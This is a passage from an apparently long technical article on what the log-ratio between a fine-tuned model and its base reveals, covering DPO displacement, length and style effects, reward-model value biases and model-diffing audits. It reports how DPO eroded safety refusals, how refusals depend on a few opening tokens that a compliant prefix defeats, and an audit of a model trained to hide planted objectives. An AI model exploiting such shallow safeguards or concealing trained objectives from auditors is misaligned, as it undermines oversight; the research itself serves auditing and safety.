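For longer responses, the similarity between the hidden states of the two responses also matters. Razin and colleagues combined these similarities into a score for each training pair. The preferred responses became less probable after training on pairs with high scores and more probable after training on pairs with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the effect.

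Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two responses to each unsafe prompt in a set, then trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. Both responses were refusals for more than 70 per cent of the prompts, so most pairs were very similar. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. After training, refusals as a group had a negative log-ratio and other answers had a positive one, although no pair in the data ranked a non-refusal above a refusal. Anyone who read the log-ratio as a reward would conclude that the developers had rewarded compliance. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest similarity scores prevented the drop in refusals.

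A preferred response can also lose probability because fine-tuning correctly favors a better response that is missing from the data. Suppose three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the base model gives them equal probabilities, and the data compare only the first two. If fine-tuning generalizes correctly to the third, the probabilities for β = 1 become 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so the preferred response falls from 0.33 to 0.24. In a simulation by Song and colleagues, in which 100 responses shared 16 features, both DPO and reinforcement learning made the best response more probable although it was missing from the comparisons. With 500 unrelated responses, DPO still shifted probability to the unseen ones, but without any information about which of them were good.

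*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes another pattern, "squeezing", in which both compared responses become less likely while probability concentrates on outputs that the model was already confident about. Some researchers change the loss to prevent displacement. The noise-contrastive method of Chen and colleagues constrains the level of each log-ratio, which guarantees that the best response has an implicit reward of at least zero at the optimum. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for general conditions under which a loss avoids displacement. In September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* still described displacement as a critical issue for methods of this kind.

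### When an explicit reward model helps

Developers can instead fit an explicit reward model to the same preferences and then use reinforcement learning. This method can also fail, because the reward model may be unable to express the true reward. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods under unlimited data and perfect optimisation, using each final model's average true reward minus the KL penalty.

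| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Language model can express the optimum | Equally good | DPO at least as good |
| Language model can't | Reinforcement learning at least as good | Either may be better |

Reward models are sometimes much smaller than the language models they help train. In 2022, for example, OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a language model with 175 billion. If such a reward model learns the wrong reward, reinforcement learning will optimise that reward. Reinforcement learning can also fail in the three-response case of Song and colleagues if the reward model gives an extremely high score to the response that nobody compared. Developers can limit the scores of an explicit reward model more easily than they can limit log-ratios.

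Even with a correct reward, the language model limits what tuning can achieve. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers programs that mark each response as right or wrong. The ideal tuned model would write only the base model's correct responses, in their original proportions. For some simple checking programs, no language model of the usual kind can represent that distribution, and the best one available may be quite different from it.

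With limited data, an explicit reward model can have lower error than DPO even when both models are flexible enough. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which only k of d features affect the reward. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least of order d/n, whereas a reward model fitted to use only a few features can achieve about k × ln d / n. If 10 of 1,000 features are relevant, these errors are 1,000/n and 69/n, ignoring constants.

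Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two routes lead to the same model if the explicit and implicit reward models can express the same set of rewards, the optimisation is exact and the language model can express the optimum. This holds for any amount of data and any coverage. It doesn't contradict Song and colleagues, who limit the size of explicit rewards but not of implicit ones, so the two sets of rewards differ.

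In practice the two routes give different results. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts by both routes, using the same starting model, human comparisons and optimiser. The first route was ordinary DPO. For the second, they fitted an explicit reward model, had the language model write 25 summaries of each post, and applied DPO to the summaries that the reward model ranked best and worst. The second route did better by 10 to 12 percentage points across different amounts of data, even though it used no additional human judgements.

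Swamy and colleagues prefer the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. An explicit reward model only has to learn to judge, while DPO needs more data because it has to learn a score for every next token, which depends on everything that could follow. If this is right, the gap should disappear when judging is as hard as writing, and they tested that in two ways. With two-word summaries, the second route gained at most about 1 percentage point. It gained nothing when the reward was the overlap with a particular human-written summary, which a judge can't compute without knowing that summary. These tests also changed the task and the source of the preferences, so they support the explanation without ruling out others. The explanation also predicts that the two routes would agree on ordinary summaries if there were enough comparisons to determine the best model completely.

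## Style, format and length in the ratio

Even if the training data fully determined the log-ratio of every response, it would be unclear which features of a response the log-ratio reflects. A common view is that it mostly reflects how a response is written, such as its politeness, stock phrases, layout and length. This view comes from research that compared base and tuned models token by token.

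### Which tokens change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had chat models answer 1,000 questions, always taking the most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked where the chat model's next token ranked among the base model's predictions. They called a position unshifted if that token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version, 77.7 per cent of positions were unshifted, 14.5 per cent were marginal, and about 8 per cent were shifted. The shifted share was similarly low in two other pairs of models.

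Most shifted tokens were stylistic words, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "Remember". Words that begin warnings and refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry", were also common. In one answer, the name "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight and length were unshifted. The two models also became more alike as an answer went on. Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly teaches a base model the style of an assistant, while the knowledge comes from base training. In support, they showed that a base model could match some tuned models when its prompt contained instructions and three well-styled example answers.

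The log-ratio depends on how far each probability moved, so a count of positions is not enough to determine it. The following invented response has 100 tokens, with roughly the shares Lin and colleagues found.

| Position | Tokens | Base model | Tuned model | Contribution of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | 78 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.054 | 4.2 |
| Marginal | 14 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 1.030 | 14.4 |
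| Shifted | 8 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 3.555 | 28.4 |

The shifted tokens make up 8 per cent of this response but account for 60 per cent of its log-ratio. If those tokens mostly reflect style, so does most of the log-ratio. Rewording the response could then change it substantially without changing the facts.

But this comparison is limited because the base model ranks each next token given the chat model's preceding text. After "Thank you for asking! The" it continues much as an assistant would, although it might never have begun that way. An unshifted position therefore shows only that the base model can continue a response the chat model has started. Researchers have exchanged tokens between models to test a separate question, how much the rest of the response depends on the few tokens that set its direction.

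### Exchanging tokens between models

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with two versions that learned to reason through reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. One came from SimpleRL, which uses GRPO, a method that generates several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The other came from DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and lets probabilities rise further in each update.

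At each position in the tuned models' own responses, the team measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the tuned and base models' next-token distributions. This is the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint, and it ranges from zero, when they are identical, to ln 2, or about 0.693. On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the divergence was near zero at more than 83 per cent of positions for DAPO and more than 98 per cent for SimpleRL. The team calculated these figures without the improbable tokens that the sampling settings exclude, but the pattern held with estimates of the full distributions. A model tuned from the same base on demonstrations differed from the base at many more positions.

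The team then let the base model write solutions. Wherever the two models diverged by more than a set threshold, the tuned model chose the token, and the base model continued from there. They also did the reverse, inserting the base model's choices into the tuned model's solutions. The table gives results for AIME 2024, counting only exchanges that changed the token.

| Tuned version | Main writer | Tokens exchanged per response | Accuracy without exchanges | Accuracy with exchanges |
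|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Tuned | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Tuned | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Swapping a few per cent of the tokens was enough to add or remove the entire gain from training. Accuracy changed gradually as more tokens were swapped, so the gain didn't depend on a single token. Many of the tokens inserted from the base model looked like reasonable alternatives to a human reader, but the solutions that followed were worse.

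The reverse experiment may overstate the importance of these tokens, because mixing two models could lower accuracy by itself. On the 2025 competition, the SimpleRL version with inserted base-model tokens scored below 4 per cent, less than the base model's own 5.3 per cent. The forward experiment is less open to this objection, because exchanging 13 tokens per response raised the base model's accuracy from 5.3 to over 14 per cent, slightly more than the tuned model achieved alone.

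The theory of rewards also predicts sparse changes. For an optimal model, β times a token's log-ratio equals its advantage. When every likely next token leads to the same expected reward, their log-ratios are all zero, so the model should change only where the choice of token affects the expected reward. DAPO has no KL penalty, so the formula doesn't strictly apply to it, but its many unchanged positions aren't evidence that the training was superficial.

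Exchanging tokens can also bring out abilities that a base model already has. In *NUDGING*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model write answers, but the 7-billion-parameter chat model supplied the next word whenever the base model's most probable next token had a probability below 0.4. Across their tests, the small model contributed about 10 per cent of the tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model scored 10.0 per cent, the small chat model 25.5, the combination 46.2 and the large chat model 48.5.

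One problem asked how many of 43 children failed to make a basketball team if 26 got called back. The base model immediately answered 21. When another small chat model inserted "Sure, I'd" and later "So, let's", the base model worked through the problem and reached the correct answer, 17. These words have no mathematical content and would count as style in most classifications, but they led the model to reason before answering. Some of the improvement on GSM8K may only reflect how answers were scored. Fei and colleagues took the last number in each response as its answer, so a base model that solved a problem and then kept writing could be marked wrong.

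These results support the claim that tuning is superficial in the sense that much of the ability was already in the base model. But the claim is wrong if it means that the changed tokens matter little. A token's contribution to the log-ratio measures how much its probability changed, which can be very different from how much it affects the text that follows.

### Sorting words into style and substance

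*The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) applied the method of Lin and colleagues to models trained on reasoning problems derived from programming contests, comparing supervised fine-tuning with GRPO.

| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

After supervised training, the words that often shifted included "requested", "allowed", "sequence", "algorithm" and "grid". After GRPO, they included "count", "sum", "configuration", "operation" and "determined". Zhang and colleagues infer that supervised training mostly taught the models how to phrase their answers, while GRPO changed how they reason.

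The lists are weak evidence for this, since "algorithm" and "grid" are no more stylistic than "configuration" and "operation". The supervised runs also lasted about 1,500 steps, while the GRPO runs lasted 190 steps at a fifth of the learning rate, so GRPO may have shifted fewer tokens partly because its training was gentler. The models' scores are more informative. For one model, Qwen3-4B, the average mathematics score rose from 64.2 to 65.0 with supervised training and to 69.0 with GRPO. If the token counts are typical of that model, GRPO improved it more while changing far fewer tokens.

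These "base" models had already learned to follow instructions before the experiment, so most of an assistant's usual style was present in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio and cancelled out. How much style a ratio measures depends on the denominator, so Lin and colleagues' finding about chat models and raw base models doesn't apply to a ratio between two later stages.

Reasoning models are a harder case for word lists. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with much smaller models of the same family and counted the positions where their most likely next tokens differed. The words at those positions included "wait", "perhaps", "maybe" and "alternatively", and most were near the beginning of a sentence. Disagreement fell from about 40 per cent at the first token of a sentence to about 15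 per cent a few tokens later.

The disagreement did not fade over a whole response the way it did in chat models. Against small models without reasoning training, it fell to about 20 per cent, then rose again to about 30 per cent. The difference in size could account for some of this, but a small reasoning model from the same family agreed with the large one much more closely throughout. Li and colleagues classify words such as "wait" as stylistic "thinking cues". But "wait" can start a check that finds an error, or the model can write it out of habit without finding anything. Telling the two apart requires seeing what the model writes next, and preferably what it would have written without the word.

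### Refusals that depend on a few words

Refusals are the clearest example of how an important behaviour can occupy only a few tokens. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that, on harmful answers to harmful requests, the chat models they studied differed from their base models mainly in the first few tokens. Base models became much safer when the researchers started the answer with a phrase of refusal, and chat models became much less safe when the answer already began with a few words of compliance.

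Suppose a base model starts its answer to a dangerous request with "I cannot" 1 per cent of the time and the tuned model does so 99 per cent of the time, while both continue in the same way after either kind of opening. Every refusal then has a log-ratio of ln 99, or 4.6, and every harmful answer has one of −4.6. This change is shallow because it affects only the opening, but it reduces harmful answers from 99 to 1 per cent.

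If someone scores only the part of a harmful answer after its opening words, the log-ratio is zero, the same as for harmless text that tuning didn't affect. Qi and colleagues proposed training on responses that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. This makes harmful continuations less probable too, so their log-ratios become negative.

### Sums and averages

If the log-ratio is 0.02 per token, it totals 2 for a 100-token response and 8 for a 400-token response. Fine-tuning made the shorter response 7.4 times as probable and the longer one about 2,980 times as probable, although it raised the probability of each token by the same small factor. If β is 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and 0.8, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the longer response a 65 per cent chance of being preferred. If the log-ratio is −0.02 per token, the totals are −2 and −8, so the shorter response has the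 higher reward.

The sum therefore tends to rise with length where tuning made the typical token more probable, and to fall with length where tuning made it less probable. The second case is why Moore and Lewis's score, when not divided by length, selected very short news sentences. Even when the average is positive, endless padding would not necessarily raise the score, because continuing where the tuned model would normally stop has a negative log-ratio, as in the earlier example about Paris.

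Dividing the log-ratio by the number of tokens gives both responses in the first example an average of 0.02. An additional sentence raises the summed log-ratio if its own log-ratio is positive, but it raises the average only if its log-ratio per token is higher than that of the text before it. Suppose a 100-token answer has a log-ratio of 5, and a useful caveat adds 50 tokens with a total log-ratio of 1.5. The sum rises from 5 to 6.5, but the average falls from 0.050 to 0.043.

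Averaging the log ratio over tokens also dilutes a change that occurs only once. In the refusal example, a harmful answer has a total log ratio of −4.6 at any length. Its average is −0.23 if it has 20 tokens and −0.0023 if it has 2,000, so a long, detailed set of dangerous instructions looks almost neutral. Token-level studies of chat models find the largest changes near the start of a response, so this dilution is likely in practice.

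Averaging is a more serious problem for recovering a reward, because subtracting one response's log-ratio from another's no longer cancels the unknown term ln Z(x) if each log-ratio has first been divided by a different length.

Suppose two responses to the same prompt have equal rewards, and so equal log-ratios, but one has 100 tokens and the other 400. If both log-ratios are −2, the per-token averages are −0.02 and −0.005, so the longer response appears better. If both are 2, the averages are 0.02 and 0.005, so the shorter one appears better. The sign depends partly on how good the reference model already was on that prompt. Ranking by the average can therefore favor long responses to one prompt and short responses to another, even if the reward doesn't depend on length for either.

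The average is still useful for selecting training data, because it measures how typical a text is of the tuned model per token. The sum remains the right choice for testing which model a text came from.

### Length in DPO

DPO trains on differences between sums of per-token log-ratios, so it can use length to fit preferences. Suppose people prefer a 400-token answer to a 100-token one. The model can widen the margin by learning why the first answer is better, or by making every token in both answers 2 per cent more probable. The second change raises the difference between the answers' log-ratios by about 6 without distinguishing good content from bad. If the data favour longer answers, the model then tends to write at length in general.

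Park and colleagues (2024) documented this problem in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* and proposed R-DPO, which subtracts a penalty of α for each token. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that, under ideal conditions, this gives the same model as subtracting α times the length from DPO's implicit reward and optimising again. The penalty then lowers the log-ratio by α/β per token, apart from a constant for each prompt. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.002, the reduction is 0.02 per token, enough to cancel the slope in the example above.

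R-DPO trains on a limited set of comparisons and may not reach this optimum, so the new model's log-ratios needn't equal the old ones minus the length penalty. Another method, SimPO, uses no reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token, so the derivation that connects log-ratios with rewards does not apply to it.

A slope of 0.02 per token could come from a reward of 0.002 for each token when β is 0.1. It could equally come from training that rewarded a friendly tone, if longer answers contain more friendly words, so the slope doesn't prove that anyone rewarded length. If training did reward friendliness, subtracting the slope would remove part of that reward.

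### A length penalty that changed something else

Lamparth and colleagues tested the effect of penalising length during reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and an explicit reward model, and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They did four runs each at λ = 0, 4 and 8, and measured the results on new questions. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, while TriviaQA requires short factual answers without offering choices.

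| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The stated confidence is the probability the model gives that its TriviaQA answer is right. Calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, and AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but at λ = 8 the model was also less accurate on TriviaQA, more confident, and worse at indicating which of its answers were right. Training without the penalty left all these measures roughly unchanged, so the penalty caused these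 changes.

Reward models often score confident answers higher than hedged ones, and hedges make answers longer. A length penalty therefore adds to the incentive to drop hedges, and the training pressure moves from length to confidence. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the difference between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, mostly because accuracy fell by 0.15, while confidence rose by only 0.04. A preference for confident wording doesn't fully explain the fall in accuracy. The TriviaQA result is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.29 to 0.52 at λ = 8. Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure whether the reward came to depend more on confidence, and they used one language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The rate at which the model abandoned its answer when a user objected, a measure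 of another form of flattery, did not change significantly.

### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the matter

The usual way to check a length correction is to apply it to a fixed collection of responses and see whether the scores still depend on length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such check can show whether a bias has disappeared or moved, even if the true quality of every response in the collection is known.

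The proof uses responses with three numerical features, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. The faulty reward is the sum of all three, and the corrected reward leaves out length. Under the reference model, each feature follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Removing length from the reward then changes average confidence and average quality, each by −1/β times its correlation with length. The table applies this to four invented reference models, with β = 1 and no correlation between confidence and quality.

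| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better, but more confident |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias relocated |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Correction does harm |

The faulty reward, the corrected reward and the test set are the same in all four rows, so any score calculated from them, such as ranking accuracy or correlation with length, is also the same. Only the reference model differs, and the test set contains no information about it.

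If the test set consists of the reference model's own responses, one can in principle predict the result by importance weighting, with weights proportional to e^(reward/β), but this may take an enormous sample. It is more reliable to have the models from before and after the correction write new responses, and to measure quality and the other features directly. This still covers only the features someone thought to measure. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for reducing bias in preference learning, and found none reported with enough evidence to establish that it removed a bias without shifting it to another feature. Their standard is strict, because they count any change in another irrelevant feature as a shift, even a welcome one such as less misplaced confidence.

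### What a length-corrected ratio rewards

The proof also covers implicit rewards. A DPO model is the optimum for its own implicit reward, so subtracting a multiple of length from its log-ratio is the same kind of correction as subtracting it from an explicit reward. The result holds for any test score that stays the same when a constant is added to the rewards of all responses to a prompt. This includes every ranking of responses to the same prompt.

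Correcting for length can go wrong, as an invented example shows. Suppose tuning adds 0.01 to the log-ratio for each token and 0.5 for each item in a bulleted list, and typical answers have one item for every 50 tokens. The log-ratio of typical answers then rises by 0.02 per token. The table shows how subtracting 0.02 per token affects three 400-token answers.

| Answer | Log-ratio | After correction |
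|---|---|---|
| No list items | 4 | −4 |
| 8 list items | 8 | 0 |
| 16 list items | 12 | 4 |

The corrected score is zero for typical answers of any length, so a simple check for length bias would find none. But it now subtracts 0.01 for every token of plain prose and still adds 0.5 for every list item, so a model trained to maximise it would learn to write short answers with many bullet points. Estimating the effects of length and lists together would avoid this particular mistake, but only if someone had already identified lists as a feature to include.

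A length correction can also fail by confusing differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt. Difficult questions tend to get long answers, so the relationship between score and length across a whole data set may be a poor guide to which of two answers to one question will score higher. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method, which fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it, on five explicit reward models using AlpacaEval. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all responses, but rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, among responses to the same prompt. For one small reward model, the correlation within prompts went from +0.088 to −0.228, so a mild preference for long answers became a stronger preference for short ones.

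This matters when someone uses the corrected score to choose the best of several answers, because those answers all share a prompt. With another of the reward models, the accuracy of the chosen answers on GSM8K fell from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent after the correction. Anyone correcting a log-ratio for length should therefore estimate the effect within prompts.

Even then, length may be correlated with other properties of a response. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict online and whom other users had judged to be at fault. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, responses that took the writer's side were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others, or about 31 tokens at four characters per token. A correction of 0.02 per token would then give a response that sides with the writer an advantage of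 about 0.6 over one that doesn't. However, when Lamparth and colleagues asked the same models for only a verdict on who was at fault, they found no reliable connection between verdict and length.

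## Values, hidden objectives and skills in the ratio

Style, layout and length make up much of the log-ratio of a typical chat answer, but fine-tuning also changes what a model recommends, which requests it refuses and how well it solves problems. Any values reflected in the log-ratio may not be the developers', because training rewards something that only partly matches their intentions, and the finished model may do things that nobody intended or rewarded. The log-ratio of a tuned model to its own base directly measures only how the model changed, so any conclusion about the reward or the intentions needs further evidence.

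### Agency and communion in ten reward models

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Brian Christian and colleagues looked for values in ten explicit reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench, a public test. Four are based on Gemma 2 language models and six on Llama 3 models. The researchers asked for the best or worst thing in one word, using 54 phrasings such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The reward models scored possible answers from a psychological dictionary. Its agency words concern individual goals ("success", "skills"), and its communion words concern relationships ("love", "friends").

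When the prompt asked for the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. This matters because a model that simply gave the word "success" a high score would do so for both questions. For five moral categories from another dictionary, the pattern mostly did not reverse. For example, the Llama-based models ranked authority words higher as both the greatest thing and the worst, which looks more like a preference for certain words than for what they stand for.

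Both groups of models favoured communion over agency, but the Llama-based models did so less strongly. Among the ten highest-scoring answers to a positive prompt, the Gemma-based models had on average 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

Most of the Gemma-based models were also larger, and the developers had used different training data. Christian and colleagues therefore trained reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma model, using identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. With a different data set, the two came close together after about 100,000 comparisons. A reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma one, and it still differed from the Llama one after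 that many comparisons.

Two teams with the same intentions and the same human judgements could reward different answers because they started from different language models. If one team trained a model to the optimum for its reward, the implicit reward would match the explicit one perfectly, including the part that came from the starting model rather than from the people who made the comparisons.

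### Weighting the log-ratio by probability

To find the source of the difference, Christian and colleagues examined the language models themselves. In both the base and the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the probabilities of agency and communion words showed the same pattern as the reward scores. They then compared the instruction-tuned models on all of the about 85,500 tokens that the two vocabularies share.

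The plain log-ratio is a poor way to rank so many tokens, because the most extreme values belong to tokens that neither model would ever write. The mixture-weighted log-ratio corrects for this by multiplying the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

score = ½ × (p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

where p is the token's probability under the first model and q its probability under the second. Of the two tokens compared earlier, the one that rose from one in a billion to one in a million has a score of only 0.0000035, and the one that rose from 0.2 to 0.6 has a score of 0.44. Swapping the two models changes the sign of every score but not its size.

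The researchers tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer the positive prompts with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty". They trained on 360 prompt-answer pairs for 50 passes, then tested whether eight measures could recover the ten words on prompts held out from training. When the test prompts had the same chat markers as the training prompts, four measures put all ten words in their top ten. Without those markers, the mixture-weighted log-ratio tied for first place with a version weighted by the tuned model's probability alone. The researchers chose the mixture for its symmetry, not because it recovered more words. Fifty passes over ten words is a large, obvious change, so the test doesn't show that the score would detect a subtle one.

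With this weighting, the score also no longer ranks answers by reward. In an earlier example, the reference model answered "Paris?" 70 per cent of the time, "Lyon." 29 per cent and "Paris." 1 per cent, with rewards of 1, 0 and 2. At the optimum for β = 1, "Paris." has the highest log-ratio, 1.18, compared with 0.18 for "Paris?". But "Paris." has a weighted score of only 0.03, while "Paris?" has 0.14. The mixture-weighted log-ratio shows which changes affect the model's output most, and a highly rewarded answer can be too rare to have much effect.

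### Two families without a common base

The table gives weighted scores for the question about the greatest thing ever. Positive scores mean that Llama 3.2 3B favours the token more than the Gemma model does.

| Token | Against Gemma 2 2B | Against Gemma 2 9B | Against Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | +0.504 | +0.830 | +1.294 |
| "Love" | −0.386 | −0.620 | −0.644 |
| Two asterisks (bold text) | −0.506 | −0.007 | −0.001 |

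"Freedom" has the highest score of all shared tokens in each comparison. "Love" has the lowest in two of them, but a formatting mark scores below it in the comparison with the smallest Gemma model. Christian and colleagues repeated the analysis for every pairing of Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairs, and the gap generally grew with model size. This is strong evidence of a consistent difference between the families on this question, but the 21 pairs are not independent, because they combine only ten models, and models in the same family share much of their data and training methods.

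Neither family developed from the other, so these scores don't show what fine-tuning did to either model. Write L and G for the tuned Llama and Gemma models and L0 and G0 for their bases. For any answer,

ln (L / G) = ln (L / L0) + ln (L0 / G0) − ln (G / G0)

Suppose both base models answer "Love" 10 per cent of the time, and fine-tuning raises this to 30 per cent for Llama and 60 per cent for Gemma. Fine-tuning tripled the answer's probability for Llama, so the log-ratio of Llama to its own base is +1.10. The log-ratio of Llama to Gemma is −0.69, which could be misread as evidence that Llama's developers discouraged the answer.

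Comparing a tuned model with its own base misses values the base already had. If a base model answers "Freedom" 40 per cent of the time and fine-tuning leaves that unchanged, the log-ratio for that answer is zero, even though the tuned model still has the leaning. The Llama and Gemma base models already differed in the same direction as their tuned versions, so the ratio probably misses at least part of the difference between the two families. An auditor who wants to know what values a model has needs to look at the model's behaviour as well as how fine-tuning changed it.

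### Tracing the training data on unrelated text

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares a tuned model with its base to find out what the tuning was about, without seeing the tuning data. The method uses logits, the numbers that softmax turns into probabilities. At any one position, the difference between a token's logits under the two models equals its log-ratio plus a constant shared by all tokens, so sorting the vocabulary by either one gives the same order.

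The method runs both models on ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each position, it picks the tokens whose logits rose most, usually the top 100. It then ranks all tokens by the number of positions at which they were picked. Using the first 30 tokens of 1,000 documents gives 30,000 positions.

One test model was a small Qwen model that researchers had trained on invented documents containing false facts about baking cakes. The logit of "cake" rose at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions, by an average of 2.94. A rise of that size makes a token about 19 times as probable relative to one whose logit stays the same. In an article about football, "cake" would still be so improbable that the model's writing would look normal, and the mixture-weighted log-ratio would be close to zero. Diff Mining can use such improbable tokens because it counts over many positions, where accidental changes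 tend to average out.

An older method uses the models' internal activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes how to average the differences between the two models' activations over the first few tokens of 10,000 web texts and translate the averages into words. Kocher and colleagues compared the two methods on cake models whose training data ranged from cake documents alone to a mixture with twice as much ordinary text as cake text. For every mixture, an AI judge found a larger share of Diff Mining's tokens relevant to baking. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 also described the training more accurately when it had those tokens.

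The comparison covers only one subject and one size of model. Fine-tuning on a single subject may also leave traces that are unusually easy to read. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* attributes these traces to overfitting on whatever all the training documents have in common, and reports that mixing in ordinary text mostly removes them from the activations. Diff Mining still worked on such mixtures, but ordinary chat training covers many subjects.

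### Topics without directions

A single ranked list combines everything that fine-tuning changed. To separate the changes, Kocher and colleagues also tried non-negative matrix factorisation. They made a table with a row for each position and a column for each token, kept the largest logit increases in each row, and set the other entries to zero. The algorithm approximates each row as a sum of a few token lists, each multiplied by a weight that can't be negative. Tokens that tend to rise at the same positions end up in the same list.

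They applied this to a model trained on false facts about both cakes and comments in Python code, and asked for five lists. One contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another mostly programming words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capitals, such as "ATERIAL" and "ENTION", because the invented documents had headings in capitals. This is a real example of the effect imagined earlier, with the model tuned on text in capitals. The other two grouped lower-case word endings and words with the same spacing and capitalisation. Three of the five lists reflected the form of the documents rather than their subject.

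A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to hide them. The simple counting method found tokens related to about a third of these biases. Variants of "AI", the theme all the biases share, were the most common, appearing among the top increases at about 60 per cent of positions. "Kotlin" appeared at 15 per cent and "chocolate" at 12.5 per cent. The tokens found also depended on the text used. Multilingual text brought out colour words, which relate to a bias about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems brought out "odds", which relates to a bias about how to write probabilities.

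The tokens show what a bias is about but not which way it points.

| Token that became more probable | Planted belief about reward models |
|---|---|
| "chocolate" | They favour recipes that include chocolate |
| "Swift" | They favour a risky way of reading optional values in Swift code |
| "Kotlin" | They penalise variables that may be empty in Kotlin code |
| "JavaScript" | They penalise semicolons in JavaScript code |
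| "Hindi" | They penalise English loanwords in Hindi answers |

An auditor who saw "chocolate" on the list couldn't tell whether the model adds chocolate to recipes, avoids it or was merely trained on text about it. Kocher and colleagues also knew the 52 biases when they matched tokens to them, and their matches include "math" and "population", which would mean little to someone who didn't know the biases. The tokens are useful mainly as suggestions for what to test next.

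In other cases the ratio reveals a change that a reader could not find in the training data. One test model had learned to like cats from number sequences that never mention animals. Diff Mining compared this model with its base model and ranked "cats", "kitten" and "pet" among its top 20 tokens.

Some changes are unintended side effects of training. When researchers added ordinary web text to the training of their test models, pornographic words often became more probable. Kocher and colleagues suggest that the web text contains such language, or that earlier instruction training had suppressed it and the new training undid that suppression. A reader who sees only a list of tokens that became more probable can't tell such a side effect from an objective that someone deliberately trained into the model.

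### Amplifying the difference

To find out what a model does, and not just which words became more probable, one can exaggerate the change and let the model write. Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, proposed this in 2025 in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. For each token,

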